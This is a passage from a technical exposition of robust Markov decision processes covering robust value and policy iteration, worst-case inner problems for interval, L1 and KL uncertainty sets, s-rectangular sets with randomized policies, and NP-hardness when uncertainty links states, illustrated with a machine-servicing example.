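Swapping V and W gives the reverse inequality, so TV and TW differ by at most γd. Each update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to the same solution from any starting guess.

This proof does not use rectangularity. Grand-Clément notes that the worst-case update is a contraction for other compact sets too. Without rectangularity, however, the update's fixed point may be lower than the return the planner could guarantee.

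### Why the solution is the best guaranteed return

Let V* be the solution of the robust Bellman equation. Let π* take a maximising action in every state, and let P* be the kernel made of the minimising rows for V*, which exist if the row sets are closed. P* belongs to 𝒫 because 𝒫 is rectangular.

The policy π* guarantees at least V*. For any kernel P in 𝒫, the average of V* under a row of P is at least the minimum over the row set, so

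V*(s) ≤ r(s, π*(s)) + γ Σ P(s' | s, π*(s)) V*(s').

Applying the same inequality to V*(s') on the right, and repeating this t times, shows that V*(s) is at most the expected discounted reward over the first t steps plus γᵗ times a bounded number. The last term goes to zero as t grows, so the return of π* under P is at least V*(s).

No policy can guarantee more than V*. By the choice of P*,

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P*(s' | s, a) V*(s') ],

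which is the ordinary Bellman equation for P*. The best return under P* is therefore V*, even for policies that use memory or randomness. Since P* is in 𝒫, every policy has a robust value of at most V*.

It follows that one stationary deterministic policy, π*, is optimal from every starting state. The order of play does not matter either:

max over π of min over P of R(π, P) = min over P of max over π of R(π, P).

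On the right-hand side, the adversary commits first. Results of this kind usually require convex sets, but the proof above does not use convexity. Grand-Clément explains this by noting that the adversary can choose a worst row for every action in advance, so he does not need to adapt to the policy. If two mechanics disagree about the machine and the owner believes that p is either 0.1 or 0.3, his plan and guarantee are the same as for the whole interval.

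P* is not the worst kernel for every policy, because the minimising rows depend on V*. A different policy may make different next states valuable, and other rows then reduce its value the most.

Non-convex sets can still be hard to compute with. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) reports results by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem on finding the robust value of a given policy. With (s,a)-rectangular sets, this takes polynomial time if the sets are convex and is NP-hard in general if they are not. The difficulty comes from the inner problem, which is easy for some non-convex sets, such as a list of twenty candidate rows, because the planner can try every row. There may be no such easy method for a set defined by complicated non-convex constraints.

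### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration applies T repeatedly:

1. Start with any value function, such as zero in every state.
2. For each state and action, solve the inner problem to find the row that gives the lowest average next value.
3. Discount this average, add the reward, and keep the highest result in each state as its new value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values barely change, then take the best action in each state.

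For the machine, the inner problem is trivial, because p = 0.3 is always a worst case.

| Update | Run, worst case | Service | V(Working) | V(Broken) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | run |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.45 | service |
| 3 | 2.16 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.95 | service |
| 10 | 4.86 | 4.98 | 4.98 | 3.62 | service |
| 50 | 7.34 | 7.46 | 7.46 | 6.10 | service |
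| Limit | 7.38 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 6.14 | service |

At the first update, all next states have value zero, so only the immediate reward matters and running is the better action. At the second, the value of a working machine is 1 higher than that of a broken one. The risk of a breakdown then lowers the value of running by 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.27, which is more than the extra 0.25 reward from running. An ordinary planner that assumes p is 0.1 calculates a reduction of 0.09 and still chooses to run the machine.

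The owner doesn't know the limit in advance, so he needs a stopping rule. Since V* = TV*, the distance from V to V* is at most the distance from V to TV plus γ times the distance from V to V*. So if the next update changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), V is within ε of V*. With ε = 0.01, the machine's values meet this condition after 63 updates, while a general bound in Grand-Clément's notes allows up to 70.

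A policy chosen from approximate values can be suboptimal. If every value is within ε of V*, the policy that looks best under those values loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 18ε for γ = 0.9. At ε = 0.01 the loss is at most 0.18. Always running guarantees 0.79 less than always servicing, so an owner with values this accurate can be sure that servicing is right.

Replacing the minimum in T with a maximum gives the optimistic planner's update. For the machine, this update uses p = 0.1 and converges to 8.59. Together, the two calculations bound the best achievable return from a working machine between 7.5 and 8.59 for every p in the set.

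### Robust policy iteration

Policy iteration works with complete policies instead of improving the values a little at a time:

1. Start with any stationary deterministic policy.
2. Compute its robust value in every state.
3. In each state, use these values to find the action with the highest worst-case result, keeping the current action if it ties for best.
4. Stop if the policy has not changed. Otherwise return to step 2.

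Step 2 is an MDP in which the adversary is the decision-maker. The adversary's actions in each state are the rows available for the action that the policy takes there, and it chooses among them to minimise the planner's return.

Suppose the owner starts with the policy of always running. If the adversary begins with p = 0.1, a working machine is worth 8.59 and a broken one 7.03. Breakdowns reduce the return, so the adversary raises p to 0.3, which lowers the values to 6.71 and 5.49. He cannot lower them further, so the evaluation is complete. In step 3, servicing once is worth 0.75 + 0.9 × 6.71 = 6.79, slightly more than the 6.71 from running, so the owner switches. The new policy has values of 7.5 and 6.14. Running once would now give at worst 7.38, less than 7.5, so the owner keeps the policy and the procedure stops.

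Two rounds are enough here, but each may take a lot of computation because it includes solving the adversary's MDP. Grand-Clément therefore considers policy iteration more computationally demanding per iteration than value iteration, although each iteration of either method multiplies the error by at most γ. Suilen and colleagues report that policy iteration still seems to be the preferred method for robust MDPs because it solves fewer inner problems. A sweep of value iteration solves one for every action in every state, whereas a sweep of policy evaluation solves one per state, for the action the policy takes. The advantage should be greatest for sets whose inner problems take the most computation, but Suilen and colleagues knew of no extensive experiment that confirmed it.

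Linear programming, the third standard method for ordinary MDPs, is hard to extend to robust MDPs. The ordinary linear program finds the smallest values that satisfy V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s') for every state and action. In the robust version, the right-hand side contains a minimum over rows, which makes it a concave function of V. The values that lie above a concave function do not generally form a convex set, so the problem is no longer a linear program or even a convex one. Grand-Clément gives an alternative linear program for row sets with flat faces, such as interval and L1 sets, but it needs a separate copy of the value function for every deterministic policy. A problem with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion such policies.

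### Solving the inner problem

Robust planning is practical only if the inner problem, finding the worst-case transition probabilities for a state and action, can be solved quickly, because the planner solves it many times. For interval and L1 sets, the planner can solve it by sorting the next states by value.

With an interval set, the adversary starts every next state at its lower limit and then hands out the remaining probability, worst states first.

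PRISM's slides on robust control give an example in which a robot tries to reach a goal. The value of a position is the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal from there. At the second update of value iteration, moving south has three possible outcomes.

| Next position | Current value | Probability limits | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.51 |
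| Intermediate | 0.46 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Goal | 1 | 0.39 to 0.41 | 0.39 |

The lower limits add up to 0.97, so the adversary has 0.03 to distribute. It assigns 0.02 to the position with no route to the goal, the most that position's upper limit allows, and the remaining 0.01 to the intermediate position. The guaranteed probability of success is then 0.10 × 0.46 + 0.39 = 0.436.

The robot can also try to move east, which takes it to the intermediate position with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it in place. At this update moving east is worth only 0.432, so south looks better. From the third update on, east is better, and the value rises towards 0.46. This is because the robot can keep trying until it reaches the intermediate position, and the early updates cover too few steps to include these repeated attempts.

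With an L1 set, the adversary uses the same sorted list to move probability equal to half the radius from the best next states to the worst one, using up the best state's probability before taking any from the second-best. In the robot example, a radius of 0.02 around the nominal probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 gives the same worst row as the intervals.

Both methods sort the S next states, which takes time proportional to S log S, and then pass through the list once. All rows use the same value function during an update, so the planner can sort the states once and reuse the order for every state and action. Each row then takes time proportional to S, as in ordinary value iteration, so protecting against the worst kernel in these sets adds little computation to an update.

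Sorting alone is not enough for a KL set, because moving probability becomes more expensive as the row gets further from the nominal one. Instead the planner can charge the adversary a price λ for each unit of divergence. For a given λ > 0, the adversary minimises

Σ q(s')V(s') + λ [ Σ q(s') log(q(s') / q₀(s')) − ρ ].

The solution is a row with q(s') proportional to q₀(s') exp(−V(s')/λ), so low-value states gain probability and high-value states lose it. Substituting this row gives

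−λρ − λ log Σ q₀(s') exp(−V(s')/λ).

For every λ, this is a lower bound on the adversary's minimum, because the bracket is zero or less for any row inside the set. The highest of these bounds equals the minimum. This replaces the problem of choosing S probabilities with a search over one number, λ, called the dual problem. The function to be maximised is concave in λ, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Each trial value of λ requires computing S exponentials, and a bisection search needs a number of trials proportional to the logarithm of the required precision.

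For the machine, a KL radius of about 0.154 around p = 0.1 reaches p = 0.3. With the final values of 7.5 and 6.14, the best λ is about 1.01 and the dual gives 7.09, which matches the direct calculation, 0.7 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 6.14. If the radius were 2.3 or more, the adversary could make a breakdown certain, and the dual would give its best lower bound in the limit as λ approaches zero.

PRISM's slides also use bisection for likelihood regions, and describe them as less conservative than intervals. The tighter set therefore requires an extra search, which is worthwhile if it changes the policy or noticeably raises the guarantee.

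### Doubt about the model and aversion to risk

The robust update can also be interpreted without assuming any doubt about the kernel. In Osogami's set, described earlier, no probability can exceed 1/α times its nominal value. To minimise the average next value, the adversary raises the probabilities of the worst states to this cap until the row sums to one. These states have a total nominal probability of α, counting only part of the last one if necessary, so the minimum is the average next value over the worst fraction α of nominal outcomes, known as the conditional value at risk at level α.

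With α = 1/3, no probability in the machine example can rise to more than three times its nominal value. The worst third of outcomes contains all the breakdowns, with probability 0.1, and enough successful runs to bring the total probability to 1/3. Breakdowns make up 30% of this third, so its average is the same as the ordinary average with p = 0.3. An owner who suspects that p could be as high as 0.3 and an owner who is certain that p is 0.1 but judges each step by its worst third will therefore both service the machine, and an observer can't tell from their choices alone which of them doubts the model.

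KL sets have a similar interpretation. If the planner fixes λ instead of the radius and drops the constant −λρ, the dual formula becomes −λ log Σ q₀(s') exp(−V(s')/λ). This is the certain amount that a person with exponential utility would accept in place of the uncertain next value. A smaller λ means stronger aversion to risk.

The match holds for each update, but not for aversion to a bad total. With p = 0.1, the worst third of ten-run sequences averages about 2.05 breakdowns. Applying the worst-third rule to each run separately raises p to 0.3 every time, which gives an average of 3. To reproduce the worst third of whole sequences, the planner would have to let the adversary at most triple the probability of any whole sequence. A large increase at one step would then leave less room for later increases, and an (s,a)-rectangular set cannot express that dependence between steps. An owner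 who cares mainly about his total for the year may therefore find the step-by-step rule too cautious.

### Software for interval models

Much of the general-purpose software for robust MDPs handles interval sets. Suilen and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model checkers PRISM and Storm both had basic support for interval models. PRISM was slightly more advanced, for example in its modelling support, while Storm was better at handling models whose transition probabilities are formulas in unknown parameters. A newer package, IntervalMDP.jl, was written in the programming language Julia. Suilen and colleagues wanted tools to support both L1 sets and sets that link the actions within a state, along with more objectives, including discounted reward. Since then, Schnitzer and colleagues have added their method for shared parameters to PRISM.

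A discounted problem can often be rewritten for a tool that maximises total reward until the process reaches a target state. Since 1 − γ can be read as the probability of stopping, the machine's owner can add a Stopped state that every action reaches with probability 0.1 and multiply all the other probabilities by 0.9. Running the machine then leads to Broken with probability between 0.09 and 0.27, to Working with probability between 0.63 and 0.81, and to Stopped otherwise. The expected total reward before stopping equals the original discounted return, so the robust value from Working is still 7.5.

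Model checkers can also handle requirements written in temporal logic, such as "avoid the hazard and visit the goal infinitely often". PRISM's slides describe how the software translates the requirement into an automaton, a small machine that tracks which parts of the requirement the process has met so far. The software then combines each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton and applies robust value iteration to the result. The policy is stationary in the combined model but needs memory in the original one, because its choice of action depends on the automaton's current state.

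An example in PRISM's slides shows how abruptly the guarantee for such a requirement can change when an interval includes zero. Suppose an action reaches the goal with a probability between ε and 0.1 and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. Repeating the action eventually reaches the goal with probability one for any positive ε, but if ε is zero, the adversary can prevent this forever and the guaranteed probability is zero. Discounting removes this jump. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the guaranteed value is only about 0.009 at ε = 0.001, close to its value of zero at ε = 0.

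Intervals can also come from simplifying a model that is too large to solve directly. The planner divides a continuous space, such as the positions and speeds of a drone, into finitely many regions and treats each region as one state. The probability of moving to another region depends on where in the region the drone is, so the planner uses an interval that covers all the possibilities. PRISM's slides cite work by Badings and colleagues (2023) that did this for an unmanned aircraft in turbulence, using samples of noise whose distribution was unknown. In such a model, the width of an interval depends on the size of the regions as well as the amount of data, so more samples alone will not shrink it to zero. The planner would also have to use smaller regions, which adds states.

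## Planning when the uncertainty links the actions within a state

In PRISM's boat example, the (s,a)-rectangular set lets the current at one position change with the boat's heading. A planner who knows that the current is the same for every heading can rule this out and often guarantee a better worst-case result.

### One choice for each state

A set 𝒫 of kernels is s-rectangular if it is the Cartesian product of sets 𝒫(s), one for each state, where 𝒫(s) contains the allowed combinations of rows for the actions in s. The adversary chooses independently for different states, but within a state his choice for one action can restrict his choice for another. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. Suppose the ten position-heading pairs in the boat example consist of two headings at each of five positions, and both headings at a position must have the same current. The adversary then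 has 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations of currents instead of almost ten million.

Ou and Bi explain that nature sees the planner's action before choosing the transition probabilities when the set is (s,a)-rectangular, but must choose them without seeing the action when the set is s-rectangular. The second assumption is usually more realistic for an unknown physical condition, since the current doesn't depend on which heading the boat picks.

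Links between actions can also come from statistics, because the estimates for all the actions in a state are unlikely to be as wrong as possible at once. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, therefore study sets in which the adversary has a total budget κ for each state. The distances between each action's row and its nominal row, summed over the actions in that state, cannot exceed κ.

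A link between actions matters when the worst case for one action rules out the worst case for another. Other links make no difference to the plan. Suppose the machine breaks with probability p on a normal run and 2p on a fast run, with p between 0.1 and 0.3. An adversary who chooses p separately for each action picks 0.3 both times. The link allows that choice too, so the guarantee is the same with or without the link.

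For example, suppose the machine has two settings, A and B. Each earns 1 per run and has a nominal breakdown probability of 0.1, and the effect of servicing is certain. The adversary has an L1 budget of 0.4 for the Working state, and raising either breakdown probability by 0.1 uses 0.2 of it, so the adversary can raise one probability to 0.3 or both to 0.2. Always using the same setting guarantees 6.71, less than the 7.5 from servicing. Tossing a fair coin to choose the setting before each run keeps the average breakdown probability at or below 0.2, which guarantees 7.53. The smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains the same kernels lets both probabilities reach 0.3, so the owner goes back to servicing.

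### Why the best policy may be random

Choosing actions at random gains little in the machine example, but in other problems it can account for the entire worst-case return. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, a discount factor of 1/2 and one unknown number p, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. From the starting state, action a₁ leads to an absorbing state with probability p, and action a₂ leads there with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the process stays where it is and earns nothing. The absorbing state gives a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 2. Reaching it through a₂ also earns an immediate reward of 1.

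If the planner chooses a₁ with probability x at every visit, the value of the starting state is

V = 2[xp + 2(1 − x)(1 − p)] / [1 + xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)].

For a fixed x, this is a ratio of two linear functions of p, so it only rises or only falls as p goes from 0 to 1. The worst case is therefore at p = 0 or p = 1.

| Policy | Return if p = 0 | Return if p = 1 | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
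| Always a₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always a₂ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each with probability 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| a₁ with probability 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Raising x lowers the return at p = 0, which is 4(1 − x)/(2 − x), and increases the return at p = 1, which is 2x/(1 + x). The guarantee is highest where the two returns are equal. This gives x² + 2x − 2 = 0, so x = √3 − 1, or about 0.73. At this x, the return is about 0.85 for every p.

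If the adversary can choose p separately for the two actions, he sets it to 0 for a₁ and 1 for a₂, so neither action ever leaves the starting state. Every policy, random or not, then guarantees 0. The planner therefore loses the entire 0.85 by ignoring the link, compared with only 0.03 in the machine example. The loss from using the simpler model depends on the problem, and a planner can measure it by solving both versions.

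Grand-Clément proves that the planner need not mix more actions in a state than the dimension of 𝒫(s) plus one. If a single unknown number moves all the rows in a state along a line, mixing two actions is enough, even if fifty are available.

Grand-Clément points out that random policies leave part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be difficult to explain to practitioners, for instance in health care. The guarantee is also an average over the coin tosses. If the coin picks setting A, that run may well face a breakdown probability of 0.3. The machine's owner could alternate between A and B instead of tossing a coin. If the breakdown probabilities never change, this guarantees 7.46, which is close to 7.53 but just below the guarantee from servicing.

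### Strong duality and the worst kernel

The main theorem concerns s-rectangular sets that are convex and compact (closed and bounded). In Grand-Clément's notes it has three parts:

- The order of play doesn't matter, as with (s,a)-rectangular sets. This property is called strong duality.
- Some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, and no policy that uses memory guarantees more.
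- There is one kernel P* that is a worst case for every such policy, and each of these policies is also optimal in the ordinary MDP with kernel P*.

The proof cannot simply apply a minimax theorem to the return, because R(π, P) is in general neither concave in the policy nor convex in the kernel. A single step is much simpler. Given next values V, define the robust Bellman operator as

(TV)(s) = max over π(· | s) of min over P in 𝒫(s) of Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s') ].

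The objective is linear in the action probabilities for fixed P, and linear in P for fixed action probabilities. Both are chosen from convex, compact sets, so by Sion's minimax theorem the value is the same whether the planner or the adversary chooses first. There is therefore a saddle point, a mix of actions and a choice of rows such that neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

T is a contraction, as before, so it has a unique fixed point V*. We choose a saddle point for V* in each state. The action mixes form a stationary policy π*, and the transition rows form a kernel P*, which belongs to 𝒫 because 𝒫 is s-rectangular. Neither side can gain in any single step, so the two bounds from the (s,a)-rectangular proof apply again. The policy π* has value at least V* under every kernel in 𝒫, and no policy, even one with memory, has value greater than V* under P*. Therefore strong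 duality holds and π* is optimal.

In the two-state example, P* has p = √3 − 1, which equals the best x. Both actions are worth 0.85 under P*, so always choosing a₁ is optimal for this worst kernel. But that policy guarantees only 0, because the adversary would respond with p = 0. A planner who finds the worst kernel and gives it to an ordinary MDP solver may therefore get back a policy with no protection. With (s,a)-rectangular sets, this shortcut is safe when P* consists of the worst rows for V*, because each action's value under P* is then also its worst-case value.

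### Why the set has to be convex

An (s,a)-rectangular set doesn't need to be convex because the adversary can fix a worst row for every action in advance. When the rows are linked, the adversary may need a mixture of two kernels, which a non-convex set may not contain.

In another of Grand-Clément's examples, no stationary policy is optimal. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to a bad state, which gives 0. Both states then lead back to the start. The planner doesn't know which action is which, and there are only two possible kernels. The best stationary policy tosses a coin to choose the action at every visit to the start. For γ = 0.9, this guarantees an expected discounted return of 2.37. A planner with memory can toss the coin once, see where the action leads, and choose correctly from then on, which guarantees 4.29.

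If the set also contains every kernel between these two, the adversary can choose the one in which each action works with probability 1/2. There is then nothing to learn, and the guarantee for every policy falls to 2.37. Filling in the set restores the theorem but discards the knowledge that one action always works. In the previous section, filling in the interval between two mechanics' estimates of a single p lost nothing.

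If the planner only wants the best stationary policy, the uncertainty set doesn't need to be convex. A stationary policy has the same worst-case return over a compact s-rectangular set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. Robust value iteration therefore still finds the best stationary policy and its worst-case return, but it can't determine how much memory would improve that return.

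### Computing the policy

Robust value iteration works as before, with the new T and the same stopping rule, except that each update must now find a mix of actions as well as a worst case. If 𝒫(s) is the convex hull of a short list of candidates, such as five currents, the update is a small linear program. The planner maximises a number t over the action probabilities, subject to the mix being worth at least t under each candidate.

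Distance-based sets lead to larger programs. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem solved them with commercial software, which Ho and colleagues consider suitable mainly for small problems. In 2018, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann published a faster method for weighted L1 sets that follows the solution as the adversary's budget grows. It relied on special properties of the L1 distance, but others adapted it to sets that limit the largest change in any entry. A different approach by Derman and colleagues (2021) is almost as fast as ordinary planning, but its worst-case rows may contain negative numbers or not sum to one, so its policies can be too cautious.

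The 2026 framework covers all budget sets whose distance is convex in the row. It begins by swapping the order of play. If the adversary commits first, the planner can simply take the best action, so the updated value is the lowest level to which the adversary can hold every action at once. The algorithm finds this level by bisection:

1. Guess a level θ.
2. For each action separately, find the allowed row closest to the nominal one that makes the action worth at most θ.
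3. Add up the distances. If the total is within the budget κ, the true level is θ or lower. Otherwise it is higher.
4. Halve the range of possible levels and repeat.

Step 2 is a projection, which finds the nearest point that satisfies a condition. The method is fast because this step handles one row at a time.

For the machine with settings A and B, the final values are 7.53 for Working and 6.16 for Broken. To hold both settings to a value of 7.6, the adversary has to raise each breakdown probability to about 0.147. This uses 0.19 of the 0.4 budget, so the adversary can push the value lower. At 7.534, each probability has to be 0.2, which uses the whole budget. The adversary can't go any lower, so the bisection ends there.

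An ordinary Bellman update for all states takes time proportional to S²A, where A is the number of actions. Wiesemann lists running times of S²A multiplied by a logarithm of S or A for KL, reverse-KL, L1 and chi-square budgets. Ho and colleagues report that their algorithms solved such problems several orders of magnitude faster than state-of-the-art commercial solvers. This is partly because commercial solvers are built for general problems. They also report that their algorithms were often only a logarithmic factor slower than methods for ordinary MDPs, and claim a time complexity one order of magnitude better than that of the specialised L1 method of 2018.

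The framework doesn't cover s-rectangular sets in which the rows are combinations of shared unknown factors, such as the boat's current or the p in the two-state example. For these sets, the planner needs the linear program above or a general method for saddle-point problems.

### A convex formulation

The linear program for ordinary MDPs is also hard to extend to s-rectangular sets, because (TV)(s) is generally neither convex nor concave in V. Ho and colleagues credit Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) with the first convex formulation.

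The method outlined in Grand-Clément's notes subtracts a small penalty from the planner's objective, equal to 1/b times the KL divergence between the planner's mix of actions and the uniform mix. This turns the maximum over actions into a smooth average of exponentials. The method then replaces each value v(s) by x(s) = exp(b v(s)). Each action now contributes a product of powers of the x(s') whose exponents add to γ. Such a product is concave, and so are the sum over actions and the minimum over kernels. The condition that x is at most its own update therefore defines a convex set, and maximising over it solves the penalised problem. The resulting values are below the true ones by at most log A / (b(1 − γ)).

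The formulation is difficult to use because its numbers are so large. The machine with two settings has three actions while it works, so an error of at most 0.01 requires b to be about 1,100. The variable for Working is then exp(1,100 × 7.53), which has more than 3,500 digits. Ho and colleagues consider the formulation remarkable because it might eventually lead to a proof that robust MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, but they don't consider it computationally efficient at present. Value iteration remains the practical choice, although it needs more updates as γ approaches one.

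### Robust planning as a stochastic game

Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, twenty years before Satia and Lave's paper on robust MDPs. In the two-player version with opposed interests, both players choose actions in each state, and their choices together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state.

An (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP corresponds to a game in which the players take turns and see everything. The planner picks an action a in state s, which moves the game to an intermediate state (s, a). There the adversary picks a transition row from 𝒫(s, a), and the next state is drawn from that row. One step of the MDP takes two moves in the game, so the discount factor per move is √γ, with the rewards rescaled to match. Neither player gains from randomising in such a game.

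An s-rectangular robust MDP corresponds to a game with simultaneous moves, in which the planner picks an action while the adversary picks a combination of rows from 𝒫(s). The planner may therefore need to randomize, as in rock-paper-scissors, where any predictable choice loses.

A stochastic game differs from the robust MDP in that both players can randomise, remember the past and see each other's earlier choices. In the robust MDP, the adversary picks one kernel and keeps it, and the planner sees only the resulting states. Grand-Clément shows that these differences don't matter for discounted returns, under the compactness and convexity assumptions above, because both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. If the adversary randomises over kernels, the average kernel has the same effect, and it lies in the uncertainty set because the set is convex.

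### Long-run average reward

Some planners optimize the undiscounted average reward per step over an infinite horizon. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, much of the theory carries over from games. If each 𝒫(s, a) is finite, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. This also holds for compact sets, but a worst kernel may no longer exist.

To see why, consider a state that pays 1 per step and has a single action. The action leads to a dead state with probability α − α², leads to a safe state with probability α², and otherwise leaves the process where it is. The dead state pays 0 for ever and the safe state pays 1 for ever. The adversary picks α between 0 and 1. For any positive α the process eventually leaves and ends up in the safe state with probability α, so the average reward is α. At α = 0 the process never leaves and the average jumps to 1, so the adversary can bring the average as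 close to 0 as he likes but cannot reach it. Discounting removes the jump, as it did in PRISM's example of an interval that includes zero.

For s-rectangular sets, stationary policies can fail completely. An adaptation of the Big Match, a game Gillette published in 1957, shows this. In the starting state, the planner can commit or wait, and p is an unknown number between 0 and 1. With probability p, committing leads permanently to a state with reward 1, and otherwise permanently to one with reward 0. With probability 1 − p, waiting leads to a state with reward 2, and otherwise to one with reward 0. Both states reached by waiting lead back to the start, so always waiting gives an average reward of 1 − p.

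A stationary policy that commits with any positive probability will eventually commit, and the adversary makes this worthless by choosing p = 0. Against a policy that always waits, the adversary chooses p = 1. Every stationary policy therefore guarantees 0. A planner with memory can wait long enough to estimate p, then commit if it seems to be above one half and keep waiting otherwise. This guarantees an average arbitrarily close to one half. The set is convex, compact and s-rectangular, so the theorem would apply with discounting. The best stationary policy then commits with probability 2(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ) at each visit, which is one in six for γ = 0.9 and one in 51 for γ = 0.99. This probability approaches zero as γ approaches one, so the limiting policy never commits.

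Game theory doesn't settle the general case either, because its results about average reward do not carry over directly to s-rectangular robust MDPs. The Mertens-Neyman theorem shows that simultaneous-move games with finitely many states and actions have a value for the average reward, so the order of play makes no difference if both players can use their full histories. But the players may have no optimal strategies, and Grand-Clément warns that good strategies may depend on the opponent's past choices. The adversary in a robust MDP chooses a kernel once, so he cannot use such strategies.

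## Uncertainty that links different states

An s-rectangular set still lets the adversary choose transition probabilities independently in each state, which is often unrealistic because one unknown quantity can affect many states. For example, a single friction coefficient determines how a robot slides at every position. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) gives the example of a patient whose genetics and demographics influence how every health condition develops, so that errors in the estimated transition probabilities are related. A rectangular adversary can combine values that cannot occur together.

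Suppose the machine's breakdown probability depends on how tightly its bearings are fitted. Loose bearings fail more often, but they are easier to replace, so repairs succeed more often too.

| Bearings | Breakdown probability of a run | Success probability of a repair | Return from always running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8.59 |
| Loose | 0.3 | 0.9 | 7.71 |
| Impossible combination | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6.71 |

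The fit can also be anywhere between tight and loose, with both probabilities the same fraction of the way between their tight and loose values. The return from running falls steadily as the bearings get looser, so always running guarantees 7.71. A rectangular set that contains these kernels also contains the last row of the table, a machine as likely to break as a loose one and as hard to repair as a tight one. A planner who uses this set therefore services the machine for a guaranteed 7.5, although running is better under every fit that can occur.

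Ignoring a link between states hurts the planner only if the worst value of the unknown differs from one state to another. If the unknown were dust, which makes breakdowns more likely and repairs less likely to succeed, the dustiest factory would be the worst case for both Working and Broken. The rectangular adversary would then choose a combination that can occur, so ignoring the link would do no harm.

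### Why evaluating a single policy is hard

Linked transition probabilities can make the worst case hard to find even when the policy is fixed. Suppose a boat has to pass through two channels, and a current of unknown strength helps it in the first and hinders it in the second. It gets through the first with probability w and the second with probability 1 − w, so it gets through both with probability w(1 − w). As w increases from 0.2 to 0.9, this probability rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and then falls to 0.09, so the planner has to compare both ends of the range to find the worst case. With many linked unknowns, the number of combinations of endpoints to compare can grow exponentially.

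Grand-Clément proves that the general problem is NP-hard by adapting an argument by Goh and coauthors. It uses Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the arrows of a directed graph that visits every node exactly once and ends where it began. Deciding whether a graph has one is a standard NP-hard problem, and the proof turns this question into the evaluation of a policy:

1. Make each of the n nodes a state with a single action, so that only one policy exists. The process starts in s₀ and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there, and nothing elsewhere.
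2. Let the adversary choose any transition probabilities along the arrows, as long as the probabilities entering each state also add up to one. This condition links the states, because sending more probability from one state to a given node leaves less room for the others.
3. Let τ be the number of steps until the process comes back to s₀. The process starts afresh each time it comes back, so its expected discounted reward is 1/(1 − E[γ^τ]).
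4. The condition on incoming probabilities makes the process spend equal time in all the states it keeps visiting. There are at most n of these, so τ is at most n on average. Since γ^τ is a convex function of τ, its expectation is at least γⁿ. The adversary therefore cannot push the reward below 1/(1 − γⁿ).
5. If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can make the process follow it. Then τ is always n, and the reward equals this lower bound.
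6. Conversely, the reward can equal the bound only if τ is always n, because any variation in τ would raise the expectation of γ^τ. By a theorem of Birkhoff, the adversary's kernel is a weighted average of kernels that consist of separate loops. If the loop through s₀ in one of them had fewer than n states, the process would sometimes follow it and come back early. The loop must therefore contain all n states, which makes it a Hamiltonian cycle.

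With four nodes and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2.91. If the arrows allow only two separate loops of two nodes each, the process returns to s₀ every second step and the reward is 5.26. A fast method for deciding whether the worst-case reward equals the bound would also decide whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

The uncertainty set in this proof is convex and has flat faces, so the problem remains hard even for sets with simple shapes. It becomes easier without the condition on incoming probabilities, because the set is then rectangular and the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Ou and Bi credit Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem with the first proofs that non-rectangular robust planning is NP-hard, and add their own proof based on logical formulas.

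NP-hardness describes how the work can grow with the size of the problem, so small problems may still be easy. The machine's owner has one unknown, the fit of the bearings, and can evaluate a policy at a few hundred values of it. With ten unknowns, a grid with only 100 values for each would have 10²⁰ points.

### The best policy can depend on where the process starts

With a convex s-rectangular uncertainty set, a single policy is optimal for every starting state and every probability distribution over starting states. Grand-Clément uses a two-state example to show that this can fail when the uncertainty in different states is linked. In the example, the discount factor is zero, so only the first reward counts, and one unknown number p between 0 and 1 affects both states.

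| State | Action | Expected reward | If p = 0 | If p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | a₁ | 1 − p | 1 | 0 |
| s₀ | a₂ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| s₁ | a₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s₁ | a₂ | 2p − 1 | −1 | 1 |

A planner who starts in s₀ should pick a₁, and the worst case is p = 1. A planner who starts in s₁ should also pick a₁, because a₂ could lose 1 if p = 0. Both planners guarantee 0.

Now suppose that the process starts in either state with probability 1/2. If the planner always picks a₁, the expected reward is (1 − p)/2, which is 0 in the worst case. But p = 1 is exactly the value at which a₂ would pay off in s₁. The planner can use this by picking a₁ in s₀ and tossing a fair coin in s₁. The expected reward is then

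½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = ¼

for every p. No other policy guarantees as much, and this one guarantees only −½ from s₁ alone. The optimal policies for the two starting distributions are therefore different, and memory cannot help because only the first action matters.

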